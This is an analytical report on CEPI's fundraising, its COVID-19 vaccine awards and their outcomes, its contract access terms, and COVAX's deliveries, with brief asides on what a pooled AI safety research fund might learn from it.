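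In September, CEPI (2026) announced $240 million from Ethiopia, Norway and Britain, although the Norwegian and British pledges alone add up to that amount. Part of the British money may already have been in the April table, which lists $26.8 million from Britain for the third plan. At the exchange rate CEPI used in September, that is £20 million, a fifth of the £100 million Britain pledged over five years. It looks very much like one year's instalment of that pledge, but CEPI did not say whether the £100 million included the earlier sum. Adding the September pledges to the April total could therefore count that money twice.

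After these corrections, the new pledges total about $270–295 million, or 11–12% of the $2.5 billion CEPI is seeking. Including money already in hand, CEPI has about $1.4 billion of the $3.6 billion it needs, or 38–39%. The equivalent figure in March 2022, about ten weeks into the second plan, was about 43%. CEPI is a little behind that level, but it still has some months before the third plan begins in January 2027. Japan's decision matters most now. It gave $300 million to the second plan, and the same amount again would bring CEPI to about 47%.

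Governments found much more money that month for fighting an epidemic than for prevention. On 23 September 2026, two days after CEPI announced its $240 million, foreign ministers met in New York to discuss the Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Africa CDC's *G20+ Mobilises U.S.$2.9 Billion for Ebola Response* (2026) put commitments at about $2.9 billion in cash and goods, twelve times as much. The American share, $886 million, was four times what the United States had given CEPI since 2017. The comparison is rough, because the $2.9 billion also pays for treatment, contact tracing and protective equipment, which are expensive and which no research fund provides. Still, Plotkin and colleagues complained about the same pattern in 2015.

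Governments would probably give the most to an AI safety fund just after a serious accident, when it would be too late for research that takes years, so the fund would benefit from having a list of projects ready. Some of the increase might last, since CEPI's core funding more than doubled in the plan that followed COVID-19, although most of the emergency money did not return.

### Signed agreements, short pledges and exchange rates

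Governments usually sign agreements for the money they promise CEPI. By the end of 2023, donors had signed agreements covering 93% of what they had promised for its second plan. The unsigned pledges came to $139 million, of which $59 million was from Canada, $45 million from the United States and $35 million from Europe. A signed agreement doesn't mean that all the cash has arrived, but it commits the donor to a schedule and lets CEPI start projects. CEPI's fundraising is therefore limited more by how much governments promise than by broken promises.

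Short pledges are another weakness. In 2022, several governments pledged for less than the full five years. The European Union's latest pledge lasts two years and ends in 2027, when its current research programme, Horizon Europe, ends. South Korea contributes year by year, and CEPI reported one annual payment of $18.9 million. According to CEPI's *Investors* page, each donor has a representative on the Investors Council for the duration of its pledge. A government that lets its pledge lapse therefore loses its seat, which gives it some incentive to renew, though evidently not a very strong one.

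CEPI offers up to five years of support for trials, but its donors make short pledges, so it has to start some trials before it knows whether it will have money for their final stages. Hatchett's answer in 2022 was to design programmes that managers could adjust as money came in, and the stage gates in CEPI's contracts help with this. Short pledges would be less of a problem for alignment research, because many projects need only salaries and computing time for a year or two, and a fund could match its grants to the length of its pledges. But the fund would struggle to offer long careers to researchers whom AI companies are also trying to hire.

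Donors can also unsettle a pool by earmarking, or restricting their money to a particular purpose. The COVID-19 money is the clearest case, and it explains how CEPI could be well funded overall in 2020 and 2021 while its standing programme remained short of money. Earmarks protect donors against unintended uses of their money, and some governments might give nothing without them. But the more of a fund's money donors earmark, the less its scientific committee decides, and a fully earmarked pool would do little more than hold and distribute donors' money.

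Exchange rates cause smaller, unintended losses. Most governments pledge in their own currencies, but CEPI reports in dollars. For the second plan, CEPI converts unpaid pledges at the exchange rate on the day of the pledge. Between December 2023 and April 2026, Norway's total fell from $581 million to $573 million, and the European Commission's fell from $304 million to $298 million. Nothing suggests that either withdrew money. Their currencies probably bought fewer dollars than CEPI had assumed. If the krone lost a tenth of its value against the dollar, Norway's latest pledge would be worth about $11 million less, which is more than CEPI's largest grant for preclinical work.

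Cuts to aid budgets threaten CEPI's funding more than currency movements do, because the same ministries often pay for all the global health funds. Gavi, which was founded in 2000 and has far more supporters than CEPI, secured just over $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it wanted in 2025, according to the Center for Global Development's *Mind the Gap*. No other donor made up for the American withdrawal. Money for AI safety research would probably come from science, technology or security budgets, so it would compete with each country's own AI programme instead of with global health funds.

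### Vaccine bonds

A donor can use a vaccine bond to give more now than its budget allows. The donor signs a legally binding promise to pay a fixed sum every year for many years. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation, a body set up mainly to raise money for Gavi, sells investors bonds backed by these promises and passes on the proceeds at once. The donor's yearly payments then repay the investors.

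Suppose a government promises $20 million a year for ten years. If investors want 4% interest, bonds backed by that promise raise about $162 million today, and the remaining $38 million of the government's $200 million pays the interest. The research fund gets less money in total but gets it sooner, which is worthwhile only when a year's delay does a lot of harm.

Norway used the facility twice for CEPI, bringing forward 600 million kroner in 2019 and another 2 billion in 2020, when speed was worth the extra cost. Bonds can raise money quickly only after the legal work is done. Spain pledged money through the facility in May 2020, but CEPI and the facility were still arranging the payment at the end of 2023. The first plan had ended by then, so Spain's $85 million now appears under the second.

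Bonds can also make later pledges look larger than they are. In 2025 Norway promised Gavi 8 billion kroner for its next five years, but, as the Center for Global Development pointed out, Norway already owed 3 billion of that under an earlier bond commitment. Australia counted old bond payments this way too. The governments weren't necessarily hiding anything, since the payments are real costs to them, but Gavi had already received the benefit. Bonds remain a modest source of money even for Gavi, which expects new bond commitments to make up $566 million of the $7.4 billion it hopes to get from donors (*Resource mobilisation update*, 2026).

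The case for bringing money forward may be stronger for AI safety than for vaccines. The yearly risk of a new pandemic is roughly constant, so research funded in 2035 is worth nearly as much as research funded today. If AI systems capable of causing a catastrophe are only a few years away, research funded in 2035 could be worth very little. But a bond requires governments to commit for a decade or more, and most of CEPI's donors have been reluctant to commit for longer than five years. It also requires enough good researchers to spend the money well when it arrives.

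## CEPI's COVID-19 vaccine investments and what they produced

CEPI spent most of its emergency money on 14 COVID-19 vaccine candidates. In its strategy for 2027–2031, CEPI counts seven of them as successes: four that WHO listed for emergency use worldwide and three that won approval in single countries. That 50% success rate is far above the usual rate of about 7%, although emergency authorisation requires less evidence than a licence. It is harder to say how much of this success resulted from CEPI's funding, because CEPI was a major funder of some of these vaccines and paid almost nothing towards others.

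### The first awards and the emergency fundraising

On 23 January 2020, when the world had 581 confirmed cases of the new disease, CEPI (2020) announced its first three awards. Two went to developers that already had CEPI contracts. Inovio, an American company, was making DNA vaccines against Lassa and MERS, and the University of Queensland in Australia was working on a platform, which is a vaccine design that scientists can adapt to a new virus by changing one component. The third award went to Moderna, an American mRNA company working with the US National Institutes of Health. Inovio's award was worth up to $9 million, and *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI)*, an article on the fund's partnerships, puts Moderna's at nearly $1 million.

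A week later CEPI opened a call for proven vaccine technologies suited to large-scale manufacturing and gave applicants two weeks to respond. Consultants counted 114 applicants in a review that CEPI commissioned and published (CEPI, 2021). Even so, four of the first nine candidates came from developers CEPI had funded before the pandemic. *Developing vaccines against epidemic-prone emerging infectious diseases*, which describes CEPI's portfolio in November 2019, lists an Oxford vaccine already in phase 1 against MERS, which is also caused by a coronavirus.

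CEPI could move this quickly because it already had money and contracts. It had raised more than $750 million of its first $1 billion when the outbreak began, according to GSK. Its board let staff redirect core money to COVID-19 in 2020 and moved it back in 2021, once donations for the pandemic proved sufficient. The first CEPI-supported trial, Moderna's, began on 16 March 2020, 53 days after the award. A fund that governments set up after the outbreak would probably still have been negotiating its rules by then.

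Larger donations followed. According to CEPI's *2021 Annual Progress Report* (2023), donors had promised about $1.5 billion for its original COVID-19 plan by the end of 2021, and the number of contributors had grown from 14 to 80 in two years. CEPI used this money to make much bigger awards, including one to the American company Novavax that eventually reached $399 million. The Chinese company Clover and the partnership between Oxford and the drug company AstraZeneca each received more than $300 million. The trade publication BioWorld reported that CEPI added up to $36.9 million to Clover's award as late as November 2021.

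By the end of 2021, CEPI had committed $1.8 billion to COVID-19 work and paid out $1.1 billion. The three largest awards made up more than half of the commitments. The commitments also included laboratories, extra trials and $537 million in forgivable loans. CEPI made the loans so that companies would reserve factory capacity and buy materials before their trials finished. A company typically repays such a loan if its vaccine sells and may owe nothing if it fails. CEPI expected to recover $470 million of the loans but had received only $35 million.

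### What happened to the 14 candidates

The table groups award sizes into bands because CEPI raised several ceilings as projects advanced.

| Developer and technology | CEPI's award | First authorisation | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford–AstraZeneca (Britain), viral vector | Over $300 million | Britain, December 2020 | WHO listing in 2021 |
| Moderna (US), mRNA | Nearly $1 million | US, December 2020 | WHO listing in 2021 |
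| Novavax (US), protein | Up to $399 million | Indonesia, November 2021 | Manufacturing delays, then WHO listing in December 2021 |
| Biological E (India), protein | Under $50 million | India, December 2021 | Used mainly in India |
| SK Bioscience (South Korea), protein | $100–300 million | South Korea, June 2022 | Arrived after the main shortage of doses |
| Clover (China), protein | Over $300 million | China, December 2022 | Late-trial results in 2021, then long delays |
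| University of Hong Kong, viral vector | Under $50 million | China, December 2022 | Still in phase 1 in January 2022; a Chinese partner took it to market |
| CureVac (Germany), mRNA | Under $50 million | None | About 48% effective in its late trial; the company withdrew its application |
| Inovio (US), DNA | Under $50 million | None | American regulators held up the late trial over questions about the injection device |
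| University of Queensland (Australia), protein | Under $50 million | None | Made recipients test falsely positive for HIV |
| Merck and Themis (US and Austria), viral vector | Under $50 million | None | Weak immune response in phase 1 |
| VBI (US and Canada), virus-like particle | Under $50 million | None | Still in phase 1 in January 2022 |
| Gritstone (US), mRNA | Under $50 million | None | Still in phase 1 in January 2022 |
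| Zerun and Walvax (China), protein | Under $50 million | None | Still in phase 1 in January 2022 |

The list leaves out a vaccine from Imperial College London. CEPI let Imperial redirect money from an earlier platform grant to COVID-19, and the vaccine got no further than phase 1. With it included, seven of the 15 candidates succeeded.

CEPI spread its money over five technologies, but every candidate trained the immune system to target all or part of the spike protein on the surface of the virus. The consultants reported this as a concern in 2020. The spike turned out to be an excellent target, so the concentration did no harm. Had it been a bad one, all 14 candidates could have failed together despite using different technologies. A pooled fund is supposed to guard against this kind of shared failure, but CEPI was exposed to it even though it could see all the applications.

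CEPI gives three explanations for its failures and delays. Some developers rushed and chose poor doses. CEPI doesn't name them, but CureVac, which used a low dose, looks like an example. Most of the smaller companies struggled to expand production, particularly when they were still developing their process while transferring it to a second factory. Shortages of raw materials and equipment slowed them further.

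CEPI rated its own progress generously. It wanted ten vaccine candidates to complete phase 1 by the end of March 2021, and eight did. It aimed for up to 2 billion doses by the end of that year, and COVAX, the joint scheme for buying and sharing vaccines, had delivered a little over 900 million. CEPI rated both goals "on track", though in the same document it admits missing some targets and attributes part of the shortfall to export bans.

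### Operation Warp Speed

The American government launched its own vaccine programme, Operation Warp Speed, in May 2020. CEPI had started its COVID-19 vaccine work four months earlier but had far less to spend.

| | CEPI | Operation Warp Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2020 | May 2020 |
| Money | $1.8 billion committed by the end of 2021 | About $10 billion at launch, later about $18 billion |
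| Main candidates | 14 | 6 |
| Advance purchases | None of its own; Gavi bought doses for COVAX | About 800 million doses ordered by August 2020 |
| First authorisation | December 2020 | December 2020 |

Warp Speed had about $3 billion for each vaccine candidate, compared with roughly $130 million at CEPI, a figure that includes spending on laboratories and extra trials. The American programme also combined push and pull funding, giving Moderna nearly $1 billion for development and then about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses. Pfizer took no development money from Warp Speed but had a $1.95 billion order that depended on American regulators authorising its vaccine, which they did on 11 December 2020, a week before they authorised Moderna's.

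CEPI could not offer companies a comparable order. It paid for development while Gavi negotiated purchases under separate contracts, and money for purchases came late. Glassman, Viehbacher and colleagues, in *Summary of Findings of COVAX R&D and Manufacturing Investment Review*, concluded that this weakened CEPI's influence over companies. None of the major global vaccine developers offered doses to COVAX in return for research money. The review also found that the shortage of funds often led CEPI to pay for one stage at a time instead of paying for trials and factories together, as it should have.

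Pooling looks worse in this comparison, but much of the difference comes from the budget and the power to buy vaccines. A pool with $18 billion and its own purchasing arm could have made similar offers. Donors probably would not have given a pool that much, however, since the largest economies do better by buying for their own citizens first.

### Which vaccines depended on CEPI

The three CEPI-funded vaccines that had a WHO listing by the end of 2021 were also among the six vaccines in Operation Warp Speed. The US government committed about $2.5 billion to Moderna, $1.6 billion to Novavax and up to $1.2 billion to AstraZeneca, in each case more than CEPI did. CEPI notes that partners co-funded most of its COVID-19 projects.

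Moderna's vaccine would almost certainly have existed without CEPI. US government scientists helped to design it and ran the first trial, and CEPI contributed less than 0.05% of what Warp Speed later paid. CEPI nevertheless counts Moderna among the "CEPI funded developers" that supplied 41% of the doses COVAX delivered in 2021. The label is accurate about who received grants, but the figure is very weak evidence of what the grants achieved.

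CEPI's part in the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine was larger. It had funded Oxford's work on MERS before the pandemic, and its later award was large enough to affect production. But the British government was also paying, the United States had placed an order, and AstraZeneca had the staff to run large trials. The vaccine would probably have reached Britain at about the same time without CEPI, though CEPI's money plausibly made more doses available elsewhere.

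CEPI was Novavax's first large backer. It made its main award in May 2020, two months before the US government made its own. Novavax was a small company that had never brought a vaccine to market, and it may have had few other offers. Production problems reduced the benefit of CEPI's funding by delaying the vaccine's WHO listing until December 2021, a year after the first COVID-19 vaccines came into use.

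Clover and SK Bioscience relied on CEPI more heavily than AstraZeneca or Moderna did, and neither had an authorised vaccine until 2022. Vaccines that depended more on CEPI therefore tended to arrive later. That counts against the claim that CEPI shortened the pandemic by much, but it doesn't show that the awards were unwise, because nobody knew in mid-2020 that mRNA vaccines would work so well. If they had failed, the slower protein vaccines would have been badly needed.

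Even a small acceleration could have justified the cost. Barnsley and colleagues' estimate works out at about 36,000 deaths averted for each day of earlier vaccination. If CEPI brought a tenth of the world's doses forward by one week, it would have averted roughly 25,000 deaths for the $1.1 billion it had paid out, or about $44,000 per death. The tenth and the week are both guesses, and nobody appears to have estimated how much sooner any vaccine arrived because of CEPI. Deaths per day also varied enormously over the pandemic.

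The strongest case for CEPI may be the work it supported besides individual vaccines. It set up a network of laboratories, ten by the end of 2021, that tested blood samples from different developers' trials in the same way so that the results could be compared. According to CEPI, more than 30 developers had used the network, over twice as many as CEPI was funding, and the network had analysed more than 15,000 samples. CEPI also supported the first international antibody standard for COVID-19, which WHO's expert committee endorsed. Any laboratory can calibrate its tests against this reference sample. CEPI paid for trials of smaller doses and of mixing different vaccines, which manufacturers have little reason to run.

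This kind of work is closer to a pure public good than any vaccine, and a rival developer gains from it as much as a partner does. Companies would have built their own tests without CEPI, as they normally do, but they had little reason to make them match each other's. The nearest equivalent for alignment research would be a common set of tests for dangerous behaviour that every developer runs in the same way.

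### What outside reviewers found

Most of what is known about the portfolio comes from CEPI, including the sums invested, the stages candidates reached and the explanations for delays. Authorisation dates are easy to check against regulators' records, but CEPI's statement that its existing contracts let it switch quickly to COVID-19 is harder to test, though the dates of the first awards fit it.

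The journal literature supports part of the claim about preparation. *Prioritizing investments in rapid response vaccine technologies for emerging infections*, an article on CEPI's choice of platforms, reports that six projects that took part in CEPI's 2017 call went on to develop COVID-19 vaccines. However, CEPI's platform programme comprised only three projects, so some of the six may not have received a CEPI grant. If any went ahead without one, they are evidence that such technologies would have been available without CEPI's funding.

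CEPI's consultants interviewed and surveyed its partners about its work up to August 2020, before any vaccine had efficacy results. Most thought that CEPI had responded quickly and chosen a balanced portfolio. Some worried that it had too few partnerships with multinational companies, which could become a serious problem if a vaccine had to be produced quickly. Others worried that its investments were far too small. Both worries proved well founded. The survey is a useful measure of CEPI's reputation, but it can't show what the grants changed.

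A review by Glassman and colleagues, published a year later, relied on interviews with 11 members of the committee that advised on CEPI's investments, including CEPI's chief executive, its head of vaccine research and the head of Gavi. The committee's chair was both an interviewee and a co-author. Because the members were assessing their own portfolio, their praise is less credible than their criticisms, which they had little to gain from making. CEPI's original plan had stopped at phase 2, and members said that, besides being short of money, it had entered the pandemic without much expertise in manufacturing or regulation. Some asked whether the committee had kept a broad portfolio for too long after the leading vaccines were clear, and noted that it had funded none of China's inactivated vaccines, which contain killed virus and were available early.

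Cambridge Economic Policy Associates, a consulting firm, evaluated CEPI's whole first plan. CEPI paid for the evaluation, but a committee of outside experts oversaw it. Hatchett (2022), CEPI's chief executive, summarised the conclusions in *CEPI Publishes Independent Outcome Evaluation of CEPI 1.0*. He wrote that CEPI had proved its concept but had fallen short in dealing with obstacles after vaccine development, working with multinational companies and poorer countries, and raising money.

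An evaluation of COVAX that Gavi published had no natural comparison group, because nobody could observe what would have happened without the scheme. CEPI's effect is hard to measure for the same reason. But 114 organisations applied to CEPI's first call, so researchers could compare developers that narrowly won funding with those that narrowly lost. Donors would learn more from that comparison than from another round of interviews.

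### Why 2020 was an unusually favourable test

Frightened governments tolerated losses that would normally embarrass them, such as paying for factory space for a vaccine that might fail.

The science was also unusually advanced when the pandemic began. Researchers had studied the spike protein of related coronaviruses for years, and both mRNA and viral-vector vaccines had already been through early human trials against other diseases. According to the *Meeting Summary* of a 2021 vaccine research forum, participants said that a fast response requires earlier investment in a broad scientific base as well as a willingness to take risks during the emergency. CEPI provided some of that base, but public research agencies provided much more.

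Because COVID-19 was so widespread, developers could run phase 3 trials in months instead of waiting for an outbreak. The US Food and Drug Administration had also announced in June 2020 that a vaccine should prevent the disease, or make it milder, in at least half of the people who received it. Because this standard was public, it was clear that CureVac's vaccine, at 48%, fell just short.

The emergency also took money and staff away from CEPI's other work. CEPI had budgeted $196 million for its standing programme in 2021 but paid out only $65 million, partly because developers had switched to COVID-19. Funders who can redirect a pool quickly will be tempted to do so, and its slower projects will lose money and staff as a result.

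Warp Speed could promise Pfizer $1.95 billion only because both sides knew in advance what would trigger the payment. A fund for alignment research could not yet specify such a condition, so it would have to rely on grants and its own judgment about when to stop them.

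## Contract terms and who received the vaccines

CEPI writes access terms into its funding contracts because it can bind only the developer and cannot stop a rich government from buying up a vaccine that CEPI helped to pay for. These terms cover price, supply, data and rights, and CEPI has to set them years before anyone knows whether the vaccine works. They had their first serious test in 2020 and 2021.

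### From fixed rules to negotiated terms

CEPI's board approved its first access policy in February 2017. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity, sat on the interim board and helped write the policy. It included commitments on prices, openness and patents, and required CEPI and each developer to agree in advance how to calculate the cost of making a vaccine. Several manufacturers with a record of bringing vaccines to market then told CEPI they could not work with it on those terms.

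In December 2018 the permanent board, on which MSF no longer had a seat, adopted a looser policy. In its *Open letter to CEPI Board Members* (2019), MSF called this "a startling reversal" and argued that CEPI could no longer ensure its vaccines would be affordable. MSF blamed pressure from industry, according to CIDRAP's *MSF questions affordable access to CEPI-supported vaccines*. CEPI's board met in Tokyo that week and kept the revision. Its chair, Jane Halton, said members had considered MSF's points in detail. Katy Athersuch of MSF told Devex, in *Battle over CEPI's access to vaccines policy deepens*, that CEPI's two-page response contained "zero detail".

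CEPI wrote in *You can't beat epidemics without equitable access to vaccines* that it wanted access terms in every agreement, but that the companies with the expertise and factories it needed would not accept a fixed set of rules.

The disagreement was about a real trade-off. Strict rules produce strong terms in fewer contracts, and the harm from losing contracts depends on which companies refuse to sign. MSF was right that the revision removed a guarantee, because a year later CEPI signed a contract with Moderna that had almost no enforceable access terms. If CEPI had refused to sign, the world would have lost very little, since Moderna's vaccine hardly depended on CEPI's money. But the revision still allowed strong terms. CEPI's agreement with the German company CureVac, signed in February 2019, two months after the change, contains some of the toughest clauses on public record.

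CEPI's *Equitable Access Framework* (2023), which governs its second plan, keeps the flexible approach. CEPI calls each deal "bespoke" and chooses clauses from a list based on the project, the partner and its own bargaining power. Each agreement must include an access plan with measurable objectives. Reviewers check progress against these objectives at the stage gates, and CEPI can end a project that is unlikely to meet them.

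CEPI has asked governments to adopt the kind of general rule it gave up itself. In comments to the negotiators of WHO's pandemic treaty, it urged them to restore a provision on conditions for publicly funded research, covering prices, data and technology transfer. The two positions can be reconciled, because a developer can avoid one strict funder by going to another but can't avoid a rule that all funders apply. DNDi (2026), a non-profit developer of drugs for neglected diseases, still describes a lack of global norms on access to the results of publicly funded research, though it adds that governments have practical experience to draw on.

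### Price, supply, data and the right to step in

Most of what outsiders know about the clauses comes from two sources. *Covax's Choices* (2020), a report by the American consumer group Public Citizen, quotes the CureVac and Novavax contracts, the only two the group could obtain, both partly redacted. Lawyers at Georgetown University's O'Neill Institute read 28 agreements with 17 partners for a review that CEPI (2022) commissioned. They later published their findings in *The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) and the Partnerships of Equitable Vaccine Access* (Halabi, Gostin and colleagues, 2023), so the review and the article are one source.

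CEPI prefers to set the price at cost plus a percentage. If a dose costs $3 to make and the agreed markup is 20%, poorer countries pay $3.60. A company paid this way earns more if it overstates its costs, so CEPI seeks the right to audit those costs. It also asks that CEPI and Gavi pay no more than the lowest price the developer charges any other buyer in a low- or middle-income country.

Some contracts are much weaker on price. Novavax promised only "reasonable" prices, and under its contract any purchase by the global body allocating vaccines counts as proof that the price was fair. In practice, the price depended on what Gavi could negotiate. The Georgetown lawyers found that CEPI's partners' promises ranged from affordable prices to terms under which the company would "suffer no financial loss", which could lead to very different prices in a poor country.

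CEPI's older contracts for diseases such as Lassa fever call for a reserve of 100,000 to 200,000 doses once a vaccine has passed phase 2. Doctors can use the doses in a large trial, or in an outbreak if local regulators agree. The developer may sell doses from the reserve if it replaces them.

The COVID-19 response required far more doses than a reserve would hold, so CEPI asked for a right of first refusal, which let COVAX buy doses before other customers. The right applied only to output that CEPI had funded, and COVAX could use it only if it had cash when the doses were ready. Novavax also had to negotiate a separate supply contract "in good faith". As a result, it committed 1.1 billion doses to COVAX, according to Think Global Health's *Global COVID-19 Contract Conundrum*.

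CEPI has been more successful with scientific data. Developers must register their trials publicly and publish the results in journals that anyone can read. The Georgetown lawyers found dozens of publications that credited CEPI's funding but couldn't tell whether anyone at CEPI was responsible for checking that partners complied.

CEPI publishes summaries of its access terms but keeps much of the contracts confidential, saying that important partners would otherwise refuse to work with it. It has conceded that COVAX and governments could have planned and negotiated much better in the pandemic if they had known which companies were selling how many doses to whom. Campaigners were still pressing CEPI to publish its pricing terms afterwards, as Devex reported in *Vaccine org CEPI under pressure to share pricing agreements*.

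If a developer fails to deliver, a public health licence lets CEPI give the developer's technology to another manufacturer without paying royalties. CureVac's contract allowed this if the company could not make enough vaccine quickly enough or at an appropriate cost during an outbreak. CureVac would then have had to hand over its technical documents immediately.

Novavax's licence was harder for CEPI to use. CEPI could use it only if at least one regulator had authorised the vaccine and CEPI was not itself in serious breach of the contract. One of several events also had to occur, such as Novavax breaching its access plan and failing to fix the breach, or refusing CEPI's request to expand the project. Novavax could help choose the replacement manufacturer, but if talks failed CEPI could appoint one alone, and Novavax agreed not to sue.

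CEPI describes these rights as a last resort, and multinational companies resist them. The rights are also hard to use once a company is continuing the work with other funders instead of CEPI. CEPI has therefore begun asking for a "first right to fund", which lets it pay for the next stage and remain a party to the project.

Good contract terms still have to be enforced, but the joint committees that oversaw the COVID-19 projects sometimes consisted of one person from CEPI and one from the company, and their meetings dealt largely with operations. A change of owner can also affect the terms. When Merck bought the Austrian company Themis in May 2020, it signed a memorandum with CEPI about worldwide access, and Public Citizen could not establish whether the memorandum had replaced Themis's earlier obligations.

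### Does a larger share of the money buy better terms?

It seems obvious that a funder's bargaining power should grow with its share of a project's budget. The contracts support this only in part.

| Developer | CEPI's COVID-19 money by November 2020 | Earlier CEPI agreement | Access terms on public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderna | Up to $1 million | None | Follow CEPI's policy and agree a fuller plan within six months; no licence |
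| Inovio | Up to $22.5 million | For Lassa and MERS vaccines | At first the same as Moderna's; later terms not public |
| CureVac | Up to $15.3 million | $34 million for its mRNA platform | Public health licence, limits on price, CEPI's consent for uses that conflict with its policies |
| University of Queensland | Up to $4.5 million | $10.6 million for its platform | Right to step in; CEPI's share of doses based on its share of costs |
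| Novavax | Up to $388 million | None | Public health licence, "reasonable" prices, supply to COVAX |
| Oxford–AstraZeneca | Up to $384 million | For Oxford's MERS vaccine | 300 million doses for COVAX, no profit during the pandemic, right to audit |

Moderna fits the idea well, as CEPI contributed almost nothing and got almost no commitments in return. Novavax and AstraZeneca fit less neatly, because CEPI got substantial commitments from both despite supplying a minority of the funding. The US government eventually committed three to four times as much money as CEPI to each company, so CEPI's share of the two funders' total was only about a fifth for Novavax and a quarter for AstraZeneca.

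CureVac fits this pattern least well. It received less COVID-19 funding than Inovio but accepted far stronger terms, because they carried over from an agreement CEPI had signed for CureVac's mRNA platform a year before the pandemic. Queensland's terms also carried over from an earlier platform agreement. Inovio's earlier contracts were for particular vaccines, and its first COVID-19 agreement contained only a short section on access.

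The timing of each deal explains these cases better than CEPI's share of the funding does. A developer weighs CEPI's offer, including the freedom it would give up, against the other offers available when it signs. In February 2019, few funders were competing for an unproven mRNA platform. Novavax signed its main CEPI contract before its large American award, and the terms still applied after CEPI had become a minor funder. By contrast, Halabi and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Pfizer, Merck and Sanofi preferred direct deals with rich governments, which paid better and attached fewer conditions.

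A funder's share of the money affects how many doses it can claim. Queensland's manufacturing partner, CSL, agreed to divide doses according to what it and CEPI had each paid, with CEPI getting first refusal on any surplus. CEPI's right of first refusal for COVAX worked on a similar basis. So a small funder that arrives early can obtain strong rights over a technology, but a claim on a large number of doses requires a lot of money.

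Halabi and colleagues concluded that CEPI got its best terms from universities and from small, new companies. This fits the argument about timing, but 17 partners are too few to separate the effects of a company's size, its alternatives and the date of signing. The lawyers interviewed only people from CEPI, in meetings that CEPI arranged. The interviewees disagreed about the small early awards, known as Step 1. Some defended backing any promising vaccine at once and leaving the detailed terms for later, while others thought CEPI could have demanded modest concessions from the start.

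Companies with the most promising vaccines usually have the most offers, so a funder tends to get its strongest terms on vaccines that arrive late or fail. CEPI's larger Step 2 agreements had the strongest clauses, but by April 2022 only one vaccine they covered had a WHO listing. CureVac's never got one. In 2023 CEPI observed that the first safe and effective vaccines tend to take most of the demand, and that countries had shown little interest in switching to later ones unless these were clearly better or cheaper.

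The problem may get worse for CEPI because its second plan moved from unproven technologies with few buyers toward platforms that COVID-19 had made valuable. An AI safety fund that wanted model access in return for grants would face a more severe version of the problem, since frontier developers already have plenty of other funding.

### How COVAX worked and what it delivered

Under COVAX, rich countries paid for their own doses, while 92 poorer ones received doses that donors subsidised. Both groups would first get enough for 20% of their population. COVAX assumed an average price of $10.55 a dose and two doses per person, so a rich country of 10 million people would commit about $42 million to cover 2 million people. In return it would have a claim on many vaccine candidates, which was valuable in mid-2020 because nobody knew which would work. The rich countries' orders would also make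 COVAX a large enough buyer to bargain with manufacturers.

This depended on rich governments buying through COVAX, but most preferred to buy directly. By March 2021 the United States had bought more than a billion doses, about three for each resident. According to Halabi and colleagues, nearly 85% of the doses administered went to high-income and upper-middle-income countries, which have roughly half the world's people. That group includes China, which made its own vaccines, so the figure overstates how much the richest countries took. The article is also unreliable in places, such as its claim that more than 95% of the world's population lacked access to a first dose at the end of 2021. That can't be right, because health workers had given 8.5 billion doses by then.

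COVAX's goal was 2 billion doses by the end of 2021. Its deliveries came much more slowly.

| Date | Doses shipped or delivered through COVAX |
|---|---|
| 29 September 2021 | 311 million |
| End of 2021 | A little over 900 million |
| 15 January 2022 | About 1.1 billion |
| 15 September 2022 | 1.72 billion |
| December 2023, when COVAX closed | Nearly 2 billion |

The September 2021 count comes from U4, a Norwegian centre for research on corruption, which put the worldwide total at 6.1 billion doses delivered. COVAX had handled about 5% of them. About two-thirds of COVAX's 2021 doses arrived in the last three months of the year, after many rich countries had already offered a vaccine to every adult. COVAX delivered almost the full 2 billion doses, but two years late.

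Export limits were a large part of the delay. COVAX relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, which made the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine under licence. The Indian government restricted exports in spring 2021 as infections surged there, and the Serum Institute did not resume shipments to COVAX until November. No contract between CEPI and a company could override that decision. Halabi and colleagues suggest that CEPI might sign three-way agreements with developers and their governments, although a government facing its own epidemic might well break such an agreement.

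Far more of the Oxford–AstraZeneca vaccine reached poorer countries outside COVAX than through it. By mid-November 2021, AstraZeneca and its partners had supplied 2 billion doses, about two-thirds of them to low-income and lower-middle-income countries. COVAX had delivered more than 175 million of those, or about an eighth. Much of the rest was made and used in India. Licensing the technology to a large manufacturer there seems to have helped more people that year than COVAX's purchases did.

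### The critics of COVAX and its defence

Storeng, Stein and de Bengy Puyvallée (2021), in *COVAX and the many meanings of sharing*, argue that talk of "vaccine sharing" hid the fact that COVAX did not share decision-making power or the knowledge and technology needed to produce vaccines everywhere. They add that COVAX struggled to share even what it had set out to, including the financial burden and rich countries' spare doses. *Risky business*, an article on COVAX's finances, makes the related criticism that the scheme continued a long history of global health programmes favouring market solutions.

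The criticism about decisions has some support from inside CEPI. People interviewed for the Georgetown review generally thought CEPI could better include the views of poorer countries. India's export limits strengthen the argument about technology, because more factories in more countries would have left COVAX less exposed to one government. Transferring technology is slow, though. Novavax, which had several manufacturing partners, spent most of 2021 trying to get production right. AstraZeneca transferred its technology to manufacturers in at least seven countries, but it chose them itself and did not share its methods through WHO's open pool.

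COVAX's defenders reply that it had no power over rich buyers. Halabi and colleagues blame governments that undermined the bargain by going directly to companies. In *Enabling equitable access*, CEPI says it was the only public funder of research that systematically used its investments to secure access, and that it gained the right of first refusal on hundreds of millions of doses when demand far exceeded supply. According to *Pandemic Agreement Must Include Levers to Redirect Pharmaceutical Industry Behaviour During Pandemics*, some of the companies' other contracts restricted the redistribution of doses, so a government with spare vaccine could not always give it away.

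The defence is correct about COVAX's powers, but it doesn't excuse the design. Rich countries had reserved most of the vaccine in advance during the 2009 flu pandemic, so COVAX's planners had good reason to expect them to do it again. A scheme that needed those countries to buy through it, but couldn't make them do so, was likely to be short of doses in its first year. Without CEPI's contracts, COVAX would probably have had even fewer vaccines available in early 2021.

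### What companies would have done without the contracts

Published contracts are good evidence of what a company promised, but the published Novavax contract omits the most important number, the percentage of production that the company had to offer for global allocation. CEPI (2021) published a review that called CEPI's handling of access terms "solid" but deferred judgment on their real effect until people were using the vaccines in an epidemic.

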